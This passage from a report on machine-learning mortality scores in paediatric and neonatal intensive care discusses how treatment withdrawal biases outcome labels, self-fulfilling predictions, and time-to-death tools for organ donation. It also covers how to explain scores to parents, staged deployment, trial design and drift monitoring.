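| Limitation: doctors decided not to start or step up such treatment | 45 | 20.5% |
| The child died despite maximal treatment | 58 | 26.5% |
| Resuscitation failed | 28 | 12.8% |
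| The child met the criteria for brain death | 21 | 9.6% |
| Unknown | 1 | 0.5% |

Each unit assigned these categories itself, and the researchers did not review them.

The share is also about half in Australia and New Zealand, but that figure counts withdrawal alone. *Epidemiology of childhood death in Australian and New Zealand intensive care units* covers 2,672 deaths between 2006 and 2016, of which 51% followed withdrawal, a share that stayed constant throughout the period. In the United States, HealthDay's *Limitation of End-of-Life Support Varies Among PICUs* describes 1,263 deaths in 2004 and 2005. Withdrawal accounted for 46%, do-not-resuscitate orders for 16% and other limits for 3%, or 65% in all. The American figures are old, but their total is within the 63% to 70% range that Mand and colleagues give for studies outside Europe.

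The share can be higher still after a cardiac arrest. *Conventional Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation Versus Extracorporeal Membrane Oxygenation-Assisted CPR in Children* reports that 74.1% of deaths followed withdrawal of life support, including 89.5% of deaths among children put on a heart-lung machine during resuscitation.

The German data suggest that these decisions may be more common for children who had severe neurological impairment before admission. Among the children who died, 24 of the 41 with such impairment (59%) died after withdrawal or limitation, compared with 49 of the 115 with no earlier impairment (43%), though chance could explain a difference of this size. The registry recorded neither a severity score nor the reasons for each decision, so nobody can tell from it how many of the children would have survived with full treatment.

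### What a model learns from these deaths

Most mortality models are trained on a single label, died or survived, so they treat a child who died despite every effort the same as a child who died after doctors stopped the ventilator.

Suppose a model flags 100 children, 60 of whom would die even with full treatment. Doctors withdraw treatment from 50 of them, chosen without regard to their prospects. All 50 die, including 20 who would have lived with full treatment. The other 50 continue full treatment, and 30 of them die. The hospital's records now show 80 deaths among the 100 children, so a model retrained on those records would estimate an 80% risk of death for similar children.

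In general, if $p$ is the risk with full treatment and $w$ is the share of children from whom doctors withdraw treatment regardless of prognosis, the recorded risk is

$$r = w + (1-w)\,p$$

The error can grow with each version of the model. If doctors withdraw treatment from 75 of the next 100 such children because of the new figure of 80%, 90 will die and the next version will predict a 90% risk of death, even though the children's chance of surviving with continued treatment has not changed.

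Withdrawal regardless of prognosis is an extreme assumption. Doctors usually stop treatment when they expect a child to die or to survive with very severe disability. At the other extreme, all 50 children would have died anyway, and the label does no harm. An analyst might hope to avoid the whole problem by leaving these children out of the training data, but that works in only one of the two cases:

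| | Withdrawal regardless of prognosis | Withdrawal only from children who would have died |
|---|---|---|
| True risk with full treatment | 60% | 60% |
| Risk learned if every death counts | 80% | 60% |
| Risk learned without the 50 children | 60% (30 of 50) | 20% (10 of 50) |

The records don't show which column a hospital is in. In the first column, they contain 80 deaths, 50 of them after withdrawal, so the number of children who would have died with full treatment could be anywhere from 30 to 80. Similarly, mortality with full treatment in the German registry could be anywhere from 1.0%, if every child who died after withdrawal or limitation would otherwise have survived, to the recorded 2.0%, if none would have. The true figure is probably nearer 2.0%, but no model trained on these deaths could be used to determine it.

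Differences in practice between groups also distort the label. HealthDay reports that in the American data, limits on life support were less frequent for Black children and in units without trainee doctors. Suppose two groups both have a true risk of 60%, but doctors withdraw treatment from half of one group and a fifth of the other, again regardless of prognosis. The recorded risks are then 80% and 68%. A model with any input that distinguishes the groups will learn a difference unrelated to how sick the children were.

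### Harmful predictions that still look accurate

Monitoring the model's accuracy would not reveal this harm. Take the same 100 flagged children in a unit that also admits 900 children without a flag, 18 of whom die:

| | Full treatment for everyone | Withdrawal from 50 flagged children |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths among the 100 flagged | 60 | 80 |
| Deaths among the other 900 | 18 | 18 |
| Positive predictive value | 60% | 80% |
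| Sensitivity | 77% | 82% |
| AUROC of the flag | 0.86 | 0.90 |

Every measure of accuracy has improved, and 20 children have died who would have lived.

van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, worked out when this happens. Their example is a cancer centre that wants to give fewer patients radiotherapy near the end of life. It decides to treat only those whom a model expects to live longest, which means those with slow-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiation. The centre therefore stops treating the patients who would have benefited, they die sooner, and the gap in survival that the model predicted grows wider.

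The proof uses a simple setting with one treatment, one outcome, and one yes-or-no fact about each patient that doctors had previously ignored. Before the model is introduced, doctors treat either everyone or no one. Afterwards, they treat only patients whose predicted outcome is above a threshold. Van Amsterdam and colleagues call a model self-fulfilling if its AUROC stays the same or rises once doctors use it, and harmful if one group then does worse than before.

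Suppose doctors use a model that predicts survival to reserve treatment for patients with good predicted prospects. If treatment helps both these patients and those with poor predicted prospects, or at least harms neither group, the model must be self-fulfilling. If doctors used to treat everyone and treatment helped the group that now goes without it, the model is also harmful. Neither result depends on how accurate the model was on earlier records, so even a model that passed external validation can do harm.

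Life support fits this pattern closely, since doctors in a PICU start by treating nearly every child and then decide which children to stop treating. In this setting, a rise in AUROC after the model comes into use is a warning sign. In simulations, the AUROC of harmful models sometimes rose by more than 0.1, even without extreme treatment effects. A fall could mean that the model is failing, or that doctors have stopped giving a treatment that was harming children with poor prospects.

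Good calibration doesn't show that using a model helps patients either. van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that if a model is well calibrated on the old records and stays so after doctors start to use it, its use has changed nothing that affects the outcome. Doctors either treat the same patients as before or have changed treatment only where it made no difference. In the example above, the model does become poorly calibrated, since 80 children die where it predicted 60. But the usual response is to refit the model to recent outcomes, which would build the 20 avoidable deaths into the new prediction. If practice then stayed the same, the refitted model would look perfectly calibrated for years.

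The theorem assumes a simpler setting than a PICU. Doctors there withdrew treatment selectively before any model existed, they weigh many facts at once, and few would follow a strict threshold. So the proof shows that this harm can stay hidden, but not how often it occurs.

### Remedies and their limits

van Amsterdam and colleagues prefer a cluster randomised trial, in which chance decides which groups of clinicians can see the score and researchers compare how their patients fare. This answers the question directly, but deaths in a PICU are rare. Detecting a rise in mortality from 2.5% to 3.0% with 80% power would take about 16,800 children in each arm, even before any allowance for the similarity of patients within a unit. That is nearly two years of admissions to every PICU in the United Kingdom and Ireland. Mortality would also be an incomplete measure, because a few more deaths could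 mean lost survivors or could mean less time on a ventilator for children who were certain to die.

A cheaper option is to compare outcomes and treatment decisions before and after the model's introduction. A unit could count how often doctors withdraw treatment, and how early in the stay, among children with similar scores. A new consultant, a new drug or a gradual trend can also change these figures. Still, if early withdrawals among flagged children rise suddenly, the unit should hide the score while it investigates.

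Developers could also build models that estimate what would happen to a child under a stated treatment. This approach, called prediction under intervention, addresses the right question for decisions about life support. It requires data on similar children who did and did not continue treatment, and on doctors' reasons for choosing either course. Those reasons often include a brain scan, an examination or the parents' wishes, which may not be in the data. If doctors at one hospital always withdraw treatment in a certain situation, its records contain no evidence about what happens when treatment continues.

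Comparing hospitals that withdraw life support at different rates might supply that evidence. In *Machine Learning Models to Predict Withdrawal of Life-sustaining Therapy*, Cobler-Lichter, Delamater and colleagues tried to predict the withdrawal decision itself in patients with severe brain injury, and expected the hospital's usual rate of withdrawal to be a strong predictor. If similar patients do receive different decisions at different hospitals, outcomes at the hospitals that continue treatment longer can show how many of these patients survive with continued treatment. The comparison still fails if those hospitals also admit healthier patients or give better care.

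### Whether the score should count in the decision

Michelson, Klugman and colleagues (2022), in *Ethical Considerations Related to Using Machine Learning-Based Prediction of Mortality*, accept that accurate predictions in the PICU could improve decisions and, through them, outcomes for children and families. They also warn that a model may copy the biases in its training data, that some models give output without an explanation, and that people who trust technology may see a computed opinion as more objective than it is. Beil, Proft and colleagues (2019), in *Ethical considerations about artificial intelligence for prognostication in intensive care*, had already argued that biased data could lead to injustice against individuals or whole groups of patients.

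A common position is that a score may inform a decision to withdraw treatment but must never trigger it. Klugman takes this view in Relias Media's *Use Caution if Machine Learning Models Are Used to Predict Mortality*, arguing that the doctor should make the recommendation and the computer should only assist. This rules out any protocol under which doctors stop treatment above a fixed score. The position is harder to apply in a conversation, where a figure of 95% may be enough to convince everyone. In adult units, limits on life support already tended to follow doctors' own low estimates of survival, so a number can act as a trigger even without an agreed threshold.

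Refusing to use accurate evidence can harm children too. Suppose 100 children each have a true risk of death of 95%, and continuing means ten more days of intensive care for each. About five would survive, and the other 95 would spend a total of 950 days on ventilators, with the pain, sedation and separation this involves. Without a score, doctors will still use their own estimates, which vary widely and can also be self-fulfilling.

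This argument is sound, but it needs a model that predicts what happens if treatment continues, and none of the mortality models described in the earlier sections does so. For a model trained on all recorded deaths, the known error runs in one direction. Withdrawal can add deaths to the records but can hardly remove any, so the model will tend to overstate the risk that a child faces with full treatment. A low score is therefore better evidence against withdrawal than a high score is in favour of it. (For a model that left out the withdrawn children, the error can run the other way.)

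A third argument is that the risk of a group can't settle what is best for one child. Doctors can't tell from a 95% risk of death whether this child will be among the 5% who survive. That objection alone is weak, because it applies equally to a doctor's prognosis, which also draws on experience with other patients. The argument is stronger when it concerns how a child would live after surviving, which a risk of death doesn't measure. *Clinical Factors Influencing End-of-Life Care in a Chinese Pediatric Intensive Care Unit* describes a unit where parents decided after the team had assessed the child's prognosis and likely quality of life. The team considered chronic disease, the child's life before admission and the suffering to be expected afterwards. Two children can both have a 70% risk of death when, if they survived, one would probably recover fully and the other would live for only a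 few painful months. Doctors and parents could reasonably choose differently for them.

For now, a unit could reasonably let a high score prompt an earlier family meeting or a second opinion, since both are harmless if the score is wrong. If a low score conflicts with a plan to withdraw treatment, and someone has checked its inputs, the team has a good reason to pause and find out why the two disagree. The score should not appear among the reasons for withdrawal. The team can test this by crossing it out of the notes, and if the remaining reasons don't support the decision, the team isn't ready to decide.

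### Predicting how soon death will follow withdrawal

Once doctors and parents have decided to withdraw life support, a prediction of how long the child will live afterwards can help them. Most children die soon after doctors remove the breathing tube (terminal extubation), but the time varies a great deal. *Withdrawal of life-support in paediatric intensive care* reports a median of 0.28 hours, or about 17 minutes, from withdrawal to confirmed death. Just under half the children took longer than 20 minutes. The paper states that it is reasonable to assume that clinical intuition predicts this time poorly.

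Families may want to know how long a child is likely to live after life-sustaining treatment is withdrawn, so that relatives can arrive in time or a parent can judge whether it is safe to leave the bedside. The timing also matters if the family wishes to donate the child's organs, because donation is possible only if the child dies within a set time, as Winter and Ledbetter (2022) note in *Predicting Time to Death After Withdrawal of Life-Sustaining Treatment in Children*. Whether a prediction is needed for donation depends on the country. According to Mand and colleagues, donation after the heart has stopped makes up 32% of child organ donation in the United Kingdom, but Germany does not permit it.

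*Machine Learning to Predict Cardiac Death Within 1 Hour After Terminal Extubation* (2021) describes the first version of a model that predicts whether a child will die within an hour of having the breathing tube removed at the end of life. The model was a recurrent network. Physician's Weekly reports that about 39% of the children who died within an hour met the criteria for donating a liver or kidneys. The network identified 93% of potential donors and raised 1.08 alerts for each correct one, so staff would have needed 13 of every 14 operating rooms they prepared. Children with a low coma score, low oxygen saturation or low blood bicarbonate tended to die sooner.

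That is a positive predictive value of about 93%, far higher than mortality scores achieve at a similar sensitivity, but the prediction is also easier because most of these children die within the hour. Suppose 70 of 100 potential donors would die within the hour. Preparing an operating room for all 100 would waste 30 rooms. A hospital using a model with the figures above would prepare about 70 rooms and waste five, but it would miss five children whose families could have donated.

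Since those 2021 results, Winter, Zhou and colleagues (2025) have validated a model for the same outcome in *Death One Hour After Terminal Extubation in Children*, using patients treated at several centres between 2009 and 2021. The project's dataset is large for this subject; a further analysis, *Analgesia and Sedation at Terminal Extubation* (2023), includes 680 patients from nine American hospitals who died within an hour. Developers have turned the model into a tool called DONATE. FindATrial's *Predicting whether a child will die within one hour* describes a project that will test the tool in real clinical settings and study its effect on families, so its benefit at the bedside is still unproven.

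HealthDay's *AI Model Can Improve Prediction of Progression to Death* (2025) describes a related model for liver donation, which researchers built on 1,616 donors and tested on 398 past donors and 207 prospective ones. Of all 2,221 donors, 961 (43%) did not progress to death, which suggests how often a planned donation may not go ahead.

The outcome label causes far less trouble here than in a general mortality model, because doctors had withdrawn treatment from every child in the data, so withdrawal can't be confused with a poor prognosis. Care could still influence when a child dies. *Analgesia and Sedation at Terminal Extubation* examined whether doses of opioids and benzodiazepines, a group of sedatives, were associated with the time to death. Staff must therefore choose these drugs for the child's comfort alone, whatever the model predicts.

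Staff must also use the tool only after the decision to withdraw life support has been made. It was trained only on children whose life support had been withdrawn, so its predictions are not valid for a child whose parents are still deciding. If staff used it earlier, a high predicted chance of donation could also become a reason to withdraw. A sensible safeguard is to lock the tool until a senior doctor has recorded the decision and the reasons for it.

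### A mortality tool designed for talks with parents

Parents of extremely premature babies face a similar conversation, sometimes before the birth. Kwok, Chen and colleagues (2025) built an online calculator to support it, described in *Developing and validating an explainable digital mortality prediction tool*. They used the records of 25,902 infants born between 23 weeks and 27 weeks and 6 days of pregnancy and admitted to 185 neonatal units in England and Wales from 2010 to 2020. Of these, 21% died before discharge.

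Kwok and colleagues compared nine algorithms and chose logistic regression because doctors are familiar with it and more complex methods performed only slightly better. Its AUROC on later births was 0.746, compared with 0.757 for the best of the others. The model uses seven inputs: length of pregnancy, birth weight relative to length of pregnancy, sex, whether the baby is a twin or other multiple, the mother's course of steroids, early rupture of the membranes, and whether the hospital has a neonatal intensive care unit.

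The published example is a boy born at 24 weeks, weighing 600 grams, in a hospital without a neonatal intensive care unit. His mother received no steroids. His predicted risk of death is 70%, with a 95% interval of 67% to 72%. The screen also shows that the predicted risk would be 45% if his mother had received a full course of steroids and given birth in a hospital with a neonatal intensive care unit.

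That second figure is useful before the birth, when a transfer may still be possible, but a doctor should not present it as the effect of changing those two things. The calculator is based on records in which the mothers who received steroids may have differed from the others in ways it does not account for. For example, some women arrive too late for treatment because labour is advancing fast. Kwok and colleagues say that the tool still needs assessment from a causal point of view. After the birth, the 45% figure can no longer guide any decision, and it could lead parents to blame themselves for going to the wrong hospital.

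The calculator was well calibrated on average in England and Wales, but it overestimated the risk for babies of Black mothers and in regions with lower mortality. In an external test on 1,051 infants from a trial in four countries, it had an AUROC of 0.728 and again overestimated the risk. It may underestimate the risk for the most premature babies, because the data leave out infants who died in the delivery room.

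Kwok and colleagues also report that using the calculator has a greater net benefit than giving comfort care to all babies or to none, for thresholds between 10% and 70%. Above the threshold, staff would give comfort care instead of intensive care. The calculation rewards correct predictions of death and subtracts a penalty for each survivor flagged:

$$\text{net benefit} = \frac{TP}{n} - \frac{FP}{n}\cdot\frac{t}{1-t}$$

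Here $TP$ is the number of flagged babies who died, $FP$ the number of flagged babies who survived, $n$ the total number of babies and $t$ the threshold. At a threshold of 10%, the penalty for each false positive is one-ninth, so one correctly predicted death offsets nine babies who receive comfort care but would have lived. Hardly any parent or doctor would accept that exchange, so a benefit at the lower thresholds does not justify using the calculator to decide who receives comfort care. The records also do not distinguish deaths that followed a decision to stop treatment from other deaths before discharge.

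Parents helped to design the calculator in two focus groups organised with a charity. They said that knowing which factors contributed to the risk would help them share in decisions. Kwok and colleagues also cite research with expectant parents, who wanted personal advice that balanced hope with realistic expectations. These findings support giving parents an explanation as well as a number. They don't show that parents understood the 70%, or that the calculator led to better decisions. Nobody has yet compared the calculator with doctors' judgement or measured its effect on real decisions, and Kwok and colleagues say it needs such studies before clinical use.

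### Telling parents that a model was used

Klugman thinks doctors should be frank with families about these systems, and observes that doctors don't always have this conversation. Parents who don't know that a model contributed to a prognosis can't ask whether it suits a child like theirs, and they may lose trust in the team if they find out later from the records.

Doctors should explain a score carefully, because a frightened parent may hear a computed figure as a verdict or conclude that a machine is making the decision. These risks don't justify hiding the score. A fair rule is that doctors tell parents about a score whenever it has influenced what they are about to say on prognosis or treatment. If the score only changed the order of the morning round, a general notice about the unit's software is enough.

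Klugman suggests explaining that the computer has "access to millions of cases" and can compare the patient with them. This would be untrue in a PICU, since the larger models described earlier were trained on roughly 10,000 to 30,000 admissions. He also sometimes calls the computer's output a recommendation, but a mortality model only estimates the risk of death. A more accurate version might be: "We use a computer program that compares your daughter's test results with those from about 12,000 earlier stays in this hospital. It estimates how many children like her died. It doesn't choose her treatment, and it doesn't take into account everything we can see about her."

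Klugman rightly adds that quoting an 85% probability "according to the AI tool" is not enough, and that clinicians should be able to ask how the tool reached it. The doctor should be able to tell parents which findings raised the risk and whether the team agrees with the score. If the team disagrees, parents need to know why. A doctor could fully explain the sedated child's false 40% by saying, "The program gave a high risk because she isn't responding, but she isn't responding because of the drugs we are giving her."

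### Putting a probability into words

There is little evidence on how parents understand a computed risk in a PICU. The wording below is therefore a suggestion based on the statistics, and a unit should test it with parents before adopting it. The example is a child with a score of 70%.

| What the doctor needs to convey | Possible words |
|---|---|
| Both outcomes, as numbers of children | "Of 100 children whose results looked like hers, about 70 died and 30 lived." |
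| The limits of a group figure | "We can't tell which of those groups she will be in." |
| The period that the score covers | "This is about whether she will leave hospital, not about tonight." |
| The effect of earlier decisions | "Some of the 70 died after their doctors and parents stopped treatment. A few of them might have lived." |
| What the score leaves out | "It doesn't tell us how well the 30 were afterwards." |
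| When the team will know more | "The scan on Thursday may change our view." |

The fourth line matters most when doctors may stop treatment. Without it, parents will naturally take 70% as the chance that their child dies even if treatment continues, which the model has not estimated.

A parent who hears "between 67 and 72" about the preterm boy may think the doctors are almost sure what will happen to him, but the interval describes only the average risk of such babies. Doctors can be clearer by leaving out the interval and naming the real sources of doubt, such as a rare condition, an examination that sedation has made impossible, or a child who has only just arrived.

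Some parents do not want a number, so the doctor can ask first and offer a plain description instead, such as "I'm worried that she may die, and I also think there is a real chance she won't." Words like "unlikely" need care, because one parent may take them to mean 40% and another 2%. Asking parents to say in their own words what they have understood will reveal most misunderstandings in time to correct them.

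Dynamic models create another difficulty because they may produce eight scores a day. A family that hears 70% in the morning, 55% at noon and 65% in the evening will be distressed by each change, although the child may have been stable throughout. The team should give a figure only at planned meetings or after a real change in the child's condition, and say what caused the change. If parents can see the screen from the bedside, the unit should either keep the score off it or explain the score before they see it.

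## Releasing the score, measuring its effect and assigning responsibility

A score that has passed a silent trial has not yet changed anyone's treatment. The unit should show it to a few people first and widen access only when that group has used it without trouble.

### A staged release

| Stage | Who sees the score | What they use it for | Condition for moving on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Four weeks | Two or three consultants on the morning round | Deciding whom to see first | Every surprising score has an explanation |
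| 2. Eight weeks | The nurse in charge and the senior doctor on day shifts | Answering high-risk flags | Staff answer nine flags in ten on time |
| 3. Eight weeks | The same roles at night and at weekends | Answering high-risk flags | Night responses are about as fast as day responses |
| 4. Afterwards | All the unit's nurses and doctors | Ward rounds and flags | Review every three months |

The times and conditions are working judgements. Too few children die in eight weeks to show whether the score helps, so these stages test only whether staff can work with it. One senior doctor and one senior nurse should be responsible for the score and sign off each step.

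Every flag needs a defined response. Nationwide Children's Hospital's *Using Machine Learning in the Electronic Medical Record to Save Lives* (2023) describes a good example from its wards in Columbus, Ohio. When the Deterioration Risk Index flags a child, someone examines the child and the bedside team meets briefly within 30 minutes. The team tries to reduce the risk and agrees a plan for escalating care. In a PICU, the nurse and doctor could check the score's inputs at the same time. They could then write down what worries them, which change would make them act and when they will reassess the child, which is useful even if the flag proves false.

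The flag should go to someone who can act on it. Becker's Hospital Review reports how RWJBarnabas Health, a hospital group in New Jersey, introduced a score for adults. A committee first checked how often alerts fired and for which patients, then adjusted the tool because it was oversensitive. It set three tiers, with a red alert from 60 points, and sent alerts to the rapid response team instead of the bedside nurse. A rapid response team brings intensive care skills to a ward, but a PICU already has those skills, so the nurse in charge and the doctor covering the bed are the natural recipients there.

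Most systems pause alerts for a while after sending one. Duke University's innovation institute, DIHI, uses a six-hour pause for its adult alert, and a PICU model in Philadelphia uses twelve hours. This reduces repeat alerts, but a child flagged at 20:00 who worsens at 23:00 may not trigger a second one. A large further rise in the score should therefore trigger a new alert even during the pause.

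Nationwide's team visited the wards before release, answered questions and ran simulations with bedside staff. Training for a mortality score should include at least one case with a false input, such as a coma score taken under sedation, and one in which the score correctly flags a child who looks well. Developers can also involve staff earlier. Georgia Tech's *AI Tool Aims to Catch Critically Ill Children* (2026) describes a ward warning tool, still in development, whose designers asked nurses how it should fit into their work before building it.

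Staff need a quick way to report a suspect score from the screen that displays it, with a choice of reasons such as "wrong data", "late" or "led to unnecessary treatment". Somebody should reply to each report within a working day, or staff will stop reporting. If the score may have contributed to harm, staff should also report the case in the hospital's ordinary incident system.

The nurse in charge should be able to switch the score off at any hour without asking permission. Reasonable triggers are:

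- a score attached to the wrong child
- a data feed that has failed for longer than one scoring interval
- twice the usual number of flags in a day, with no obvious reason
- serious harm to which the score may have contributed
- an unexplained rise in early decisions to withdraw life support.

The screen should then read "Score unavailable since 02:10". Leaving the last known percentage on display could mislead staff. Switching the score off is safe only if the unit did not reduce its ordinary monitoring when it introduced the score.

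### Evidence from children's hospitals

The closest evidence of benefit comes from wards, and it concerns deterioration rather than death. In the first 18 months of Nationwide's pilot there were three deterioration events, 77% fewer than the 13.1 expected from the rate in earlier years. Chance would rarely produce such a gap, but with so few events the true reduction could be anywhere from about a third to 95%.

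The pilot had no comparison wards, so other changes could explain part of the fall. It began in early 2021, when the pandemic was still affecting which children came to hospital. The huddles are a less likely explanation, because the hospital already held them under an older warning programme. The new index was a better trigger for them, detecting 53% of events compared with 22% for the old programme, and raising 121 alarms per detected event instead of 276. But the visits and simulations may also have renewed attention to children at risk.

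Akron Children's in Ohio piloted a different score, the Rothman Index. The Children's Hospital Association's *Using AI to Forecast Patient Deterioration* (2024) reports nearly 40% fewer crisis response calls in one acute care unit. Staff decide when to call, so the drop could reflect fewer crises or more reluctance to ask for help.

These results may not carry over to a PICU, even if the scores caused them. Ward staff can transfer a deteriorating child to intensive care, which has more staff and equipment, but a child in a PICU is already there. A PICU score can help only if it leads the team to notice a problem sooner or treat it differently.

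The best recent test in a PICU measured how well a model detected critical events, not whether it helped patients. In *P-WIN deployment*, Tweedy, Mehta and colleagues (2026) ran the model silently at the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia from January to April 2026. Every 30 minutes it estimated the risk of a critical event, meaning resuscitation, connection to a heart-lung machine, an emergency dose of adrenaline or an unplanned breathing tube. The analysis covered 99 events in 62 of 1,005 patients.

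| Warning method | Events flagged 1 to 24 hours ahead | Alerts followed by an event |
|---|---|---|
| P-WIN | 73% | 4% |
| The unit's existing rule-based tool | 39% | 3% |
| Staff huddles every 12 hours | 23% | 10% |

The last row probably understates how good staff judgement is, because the huddles had a broader purpose than predicting these four events. P-WIN also raised more alerts than the existing tool. When Tweedy and colleagues set P-WIN's threshold to produce the same number of alerts, it still detected 61% of events.

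P-WIN raised 0.21 alerts per patient-day. In a unit with eight children, that is roughly one or two alerts a day, with about one true alert a fortnight. This workload seems tolerable, but Tweedy and colleagues accept that a 4% hit rate may be too low for alerts that interrupt staff. They suggest showing moderate risks on a display or at the huddle and interrupting staff only for the highest risks. Half of the events the model missed came within about 25 hours of admission, when it was weakest.

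### Evidence from adults

Adult studies are larger and more encouraging. Rutgers Health's *RWJBarnabas Health and Rutgers Researchers Find AI Tool Helps Detect Patients* reports on 23,132 high-risk patients at 11 hospitals. Their mortality fell from 23.1% to 18.6% after the hospitals introduced the Epic Deterioration Index, a score built into a widely used electronic record. Rapid response teams saw 37.5% of these patients, up from 25.3%, and transfers to intensive care did not rise significantly.

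The raw figures correspond to 24% lower odds of death, but the reduction was 18% after adjustment for risk. Some of the fall therefore came from differences between the patients in the two periods, and adjustment may not have removed the full effect of those differences. The index also uses nursing assessments, so if staff charted more fully after training, it might have labelled more patients who were only moderately ill as high-risk. That would lower the death rate in the high-risk group without saving anyone. The researchers credit the combination of staff education, alerts and response teams, not the algorithm alone.

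An earlier study of the same index, *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration*, used a more careful comparison. It covered 9,938 patients at one hospital in 2021 and 2022. Patients just above and just below the alert threshold are similarly sick, but only those above it trigger an alert, so a sudden difference in outcomes at the threshold suggests that the alert caused it. The risk of a rapid response call, transfer to intensive care or cardiac arrest was 10.4 percentage points lower for patients just above the threshold.

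Two of those three outcomes are staff decisions. Fewer rapid response calls counted as success in this hospital, while in New Jersey more calls were part of the explanation for fewer deaths. Both readings make some sense, but a count of calls alone can't show whether patients did better.

In a randomised trial published in 2025, Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues tested CONCERN, a system that infers nurses' worry from the pattern of their charting, in 74 American hospital units. The hazard of death was 36% lower where staff could see the score. This complicates the earlier objection to models that partly measure staff concern, because such a model may help by alerting doctors to a nurse's worry even if it gives the nurse no new information.

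This evidence does not show that a PICU mortality score saves lives. The patients were adults, who die in hospital far more often than children, and from different causes. The systems were designed to detect deterioration that staff might reverse, while about half of PICU deaths follow a decision to withdraw or limit treatment. In New Jersey, the score was introduced together with training and a faster response, so a unit that bought only the software could not expect the same result.

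### A trial that could settle the question

In a useful trial, every participating PICU would hold the same huddles and receive the same training. The trial would randomise only whether the new score or the unit's existing warning method triggers the huddle, so any difference would come from the score.

Randomising whole units is better than randomising individual children, because if children were randomised, the same doctors would treat both groups and might apply what they learned from one to the other. Each unit could show the score for six months and hide it for six, in random order, so that it serves as its own comparison. But staff can't unlearn what they picked up from the score, so the analysis should leave out the first weeks after each switch.

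The number of children is the main obstacle. These figures assume an 80% chance of detecting a real effect:

| Outcome and improvement | Children per group | Time needed if every PICU in the UK and Ireland took part |
|---|---|---|
| Mortality falls from 2.5% to 2.0% | 13,800 | 1.5 years |
| Mortality falls from 2.5% to 2.3% | 92,000 | 10 years |
| Critical events fall from 5.5% to 4.4% of admissions | 6,100 | 8 months |

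The second row is closer to what a score could plausibly achieve. In a unit with 25 deaths a year, about 12 would occur after full treatment. The score might flag ten of those, and if staff could prevent one in five, two children would survive and mortality would fall from 2.5% to 2.3%.

Randomising units rather than individual children increases the number of children needed, because children in the same unit tend to have similar outcomes. If each unit contributes 1,000 children to each group and the correlation between their outcomes is only 0.001, a simple comparison between units needs twice as many children. The switching design offsets part of this increase.

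The trial could also focus on flagged children, with the software recording flags without showing them to staff while the score is hidden. Detecting a one-fifth reduction in deaths among flagged children would then take about 14,900 admissions per group, instead of 22,000 if the analysis included everyone. But the trial must still count deaths among unflagged children, since a low score might make staff less watchful.

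Critical events are more common than deaths, as the third row shows using Philadelphia's rate. They are a risky main outcome, though, because a good warning might lead a doctor to insert a breathing tube earlier, and the trial would count that as harm. A better choice is the number of days in the first 28 that a child is alive and needs no organ support, counting death as the worst result. Secondary outcomes should include:

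- deaths, split into those that followed withdrawal or limitation of treatment and those despite full treatment
- how often and how early doctors withdraw treatment
- new disability at discharge and six months later
- time to a doctor's review, and the number of tests and treatments
- staff time spent on flags.

Counting deaths after withdrawal of treatment separately from other deaths matters because, in a combined total, extra deaths from withdrawals prompted by the score and lives saved elsewhere could mask each other. An independent board should see both figures during the trial and be able to stop it.

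A randomised trial of a related tool for children seems to be under way. PaidTrials' listing, *Randomized Controlled Trial of Predicting Intensive Care Transfers and Other UnfoReseen Events*, gives a participation deadline of 1 January 2027. The tool, PICTURE Pediatric, updates a child's deterioration risk every 15 minutes. It is meant to catch deterioration early enough to reduce transfers to intensive care, so the trial's result will be more relevant to wards than to PICUs.

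### Drift, and success that looks like failure

Drift is a change in a model's patients, in its data or in how the data relate to the risk of death, after the model has been built. A new transplant programme can bring in children unlike those in the training data. A better treatment can lower the risk of death that a warning sign used to indicate. A laboratory can also change its units from mmol/L to mg/dL, so that a lactate of 2 is reported as 18. A model that still reads the result as mmol/L will then predict a very high risk of death for a healthy child.

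Drift is not always fast. P-WIN, trained on stays from 2014 to 2020, caught 80% of events in 2021–22 and 73% in 2026. With only 99 events, chance could explain the difference.

A unit that watches only the model's accuracy can mistake success for drift. Take the example unit with 118 flags a year, 20 of them for children who die, and assume generously that acting on those flags prevents ten deaths. Compare that with a data fault that makes the model miss ten more deaths:

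| | Before release | Staff prevent ten deaths | A data fault weakens the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flags | 118 | 118 | 118 |
| Flagged children who die | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| Unflagged children who die | 5 | 5 | 15 |
| All deaths | 25 | 15 | 25 |
| Positive predictive value | 17% | 8.5% | 8.5% |
| Sensitivity | 80% | 67% | 40% |

Positive predictive value halves and sensitivity falls in both cases. The two cases can be distinguished by deaths among unflagged children, because a rise from 5 to 15 would almost never happen by chance. The fall in total deaths from 25 to 15 is weaker evidence, since chance alone would produce 15 or fewer about once in 45 years.

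Refitting the model to the new outcomes, the usual repair, would undo the success. The refitted model would give lower scores to children with these readings because they now usually survive, but they survive because staff respond to the flag. The flags would then stop, and the deaths may return. An accuracy chart also would not show the opposite problem, in which treatment withdrawals make a harmful score look more accurate.

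It is better to monitor several things that fail in different ways:

| What to monitor | How often | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Range, units, age and missing share of each input | Daily, by software | Laboratory changes and broken feeds |
| Number of flags, and share of children scored | Weekly | Sudden drift |
| Time from flag to examination, and any change in treatment | Monthly | Alert fatigue or overreaction |
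| A sample of flags that clinicians review without knowing the outcome: was the child in danger at the time? | Monthly | Whether flags are still correct when treatment works |
| Deaths and emergencies among unflagged children | Every three months | Missed danger |
| Deaths compared with the number PIM3 expects | Yearly | Change in overall results |
| Timing and frequency of treatment withdrawal at similar scores | Every three months | Self-fulfilling predictions |

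PIM3 is useful for measuring the effect of a dynamic score because it uses readings taken so early in the stay that the score can hardly have influenced them. PIM3's calibration can also drift, so the unit should compare its standardised mortality ratio with those of other units in the same year.

Data faults need the most frequent checks. During P-WIN's run, requests to the hospital record failed intermittently, and the software then used the most recent stored data if it had any. That is reasonable in a silent study, but at the bedside the screen would have to show how old the data are.

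Fairness checks after release need the same caution as those before it. P-WIN detected 83% of events in white patients and 57% in Black patients. Tweedy and colleagues report no significant difference (p = 0.07) and describe the model as fair across groups, though they acknowledge that some groups had few events. The non-significant result does not establish that the model is fair. A unit that found a 26-point gap should keep collecting data and review each missed event.

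### When the United States treats the software as a medical device

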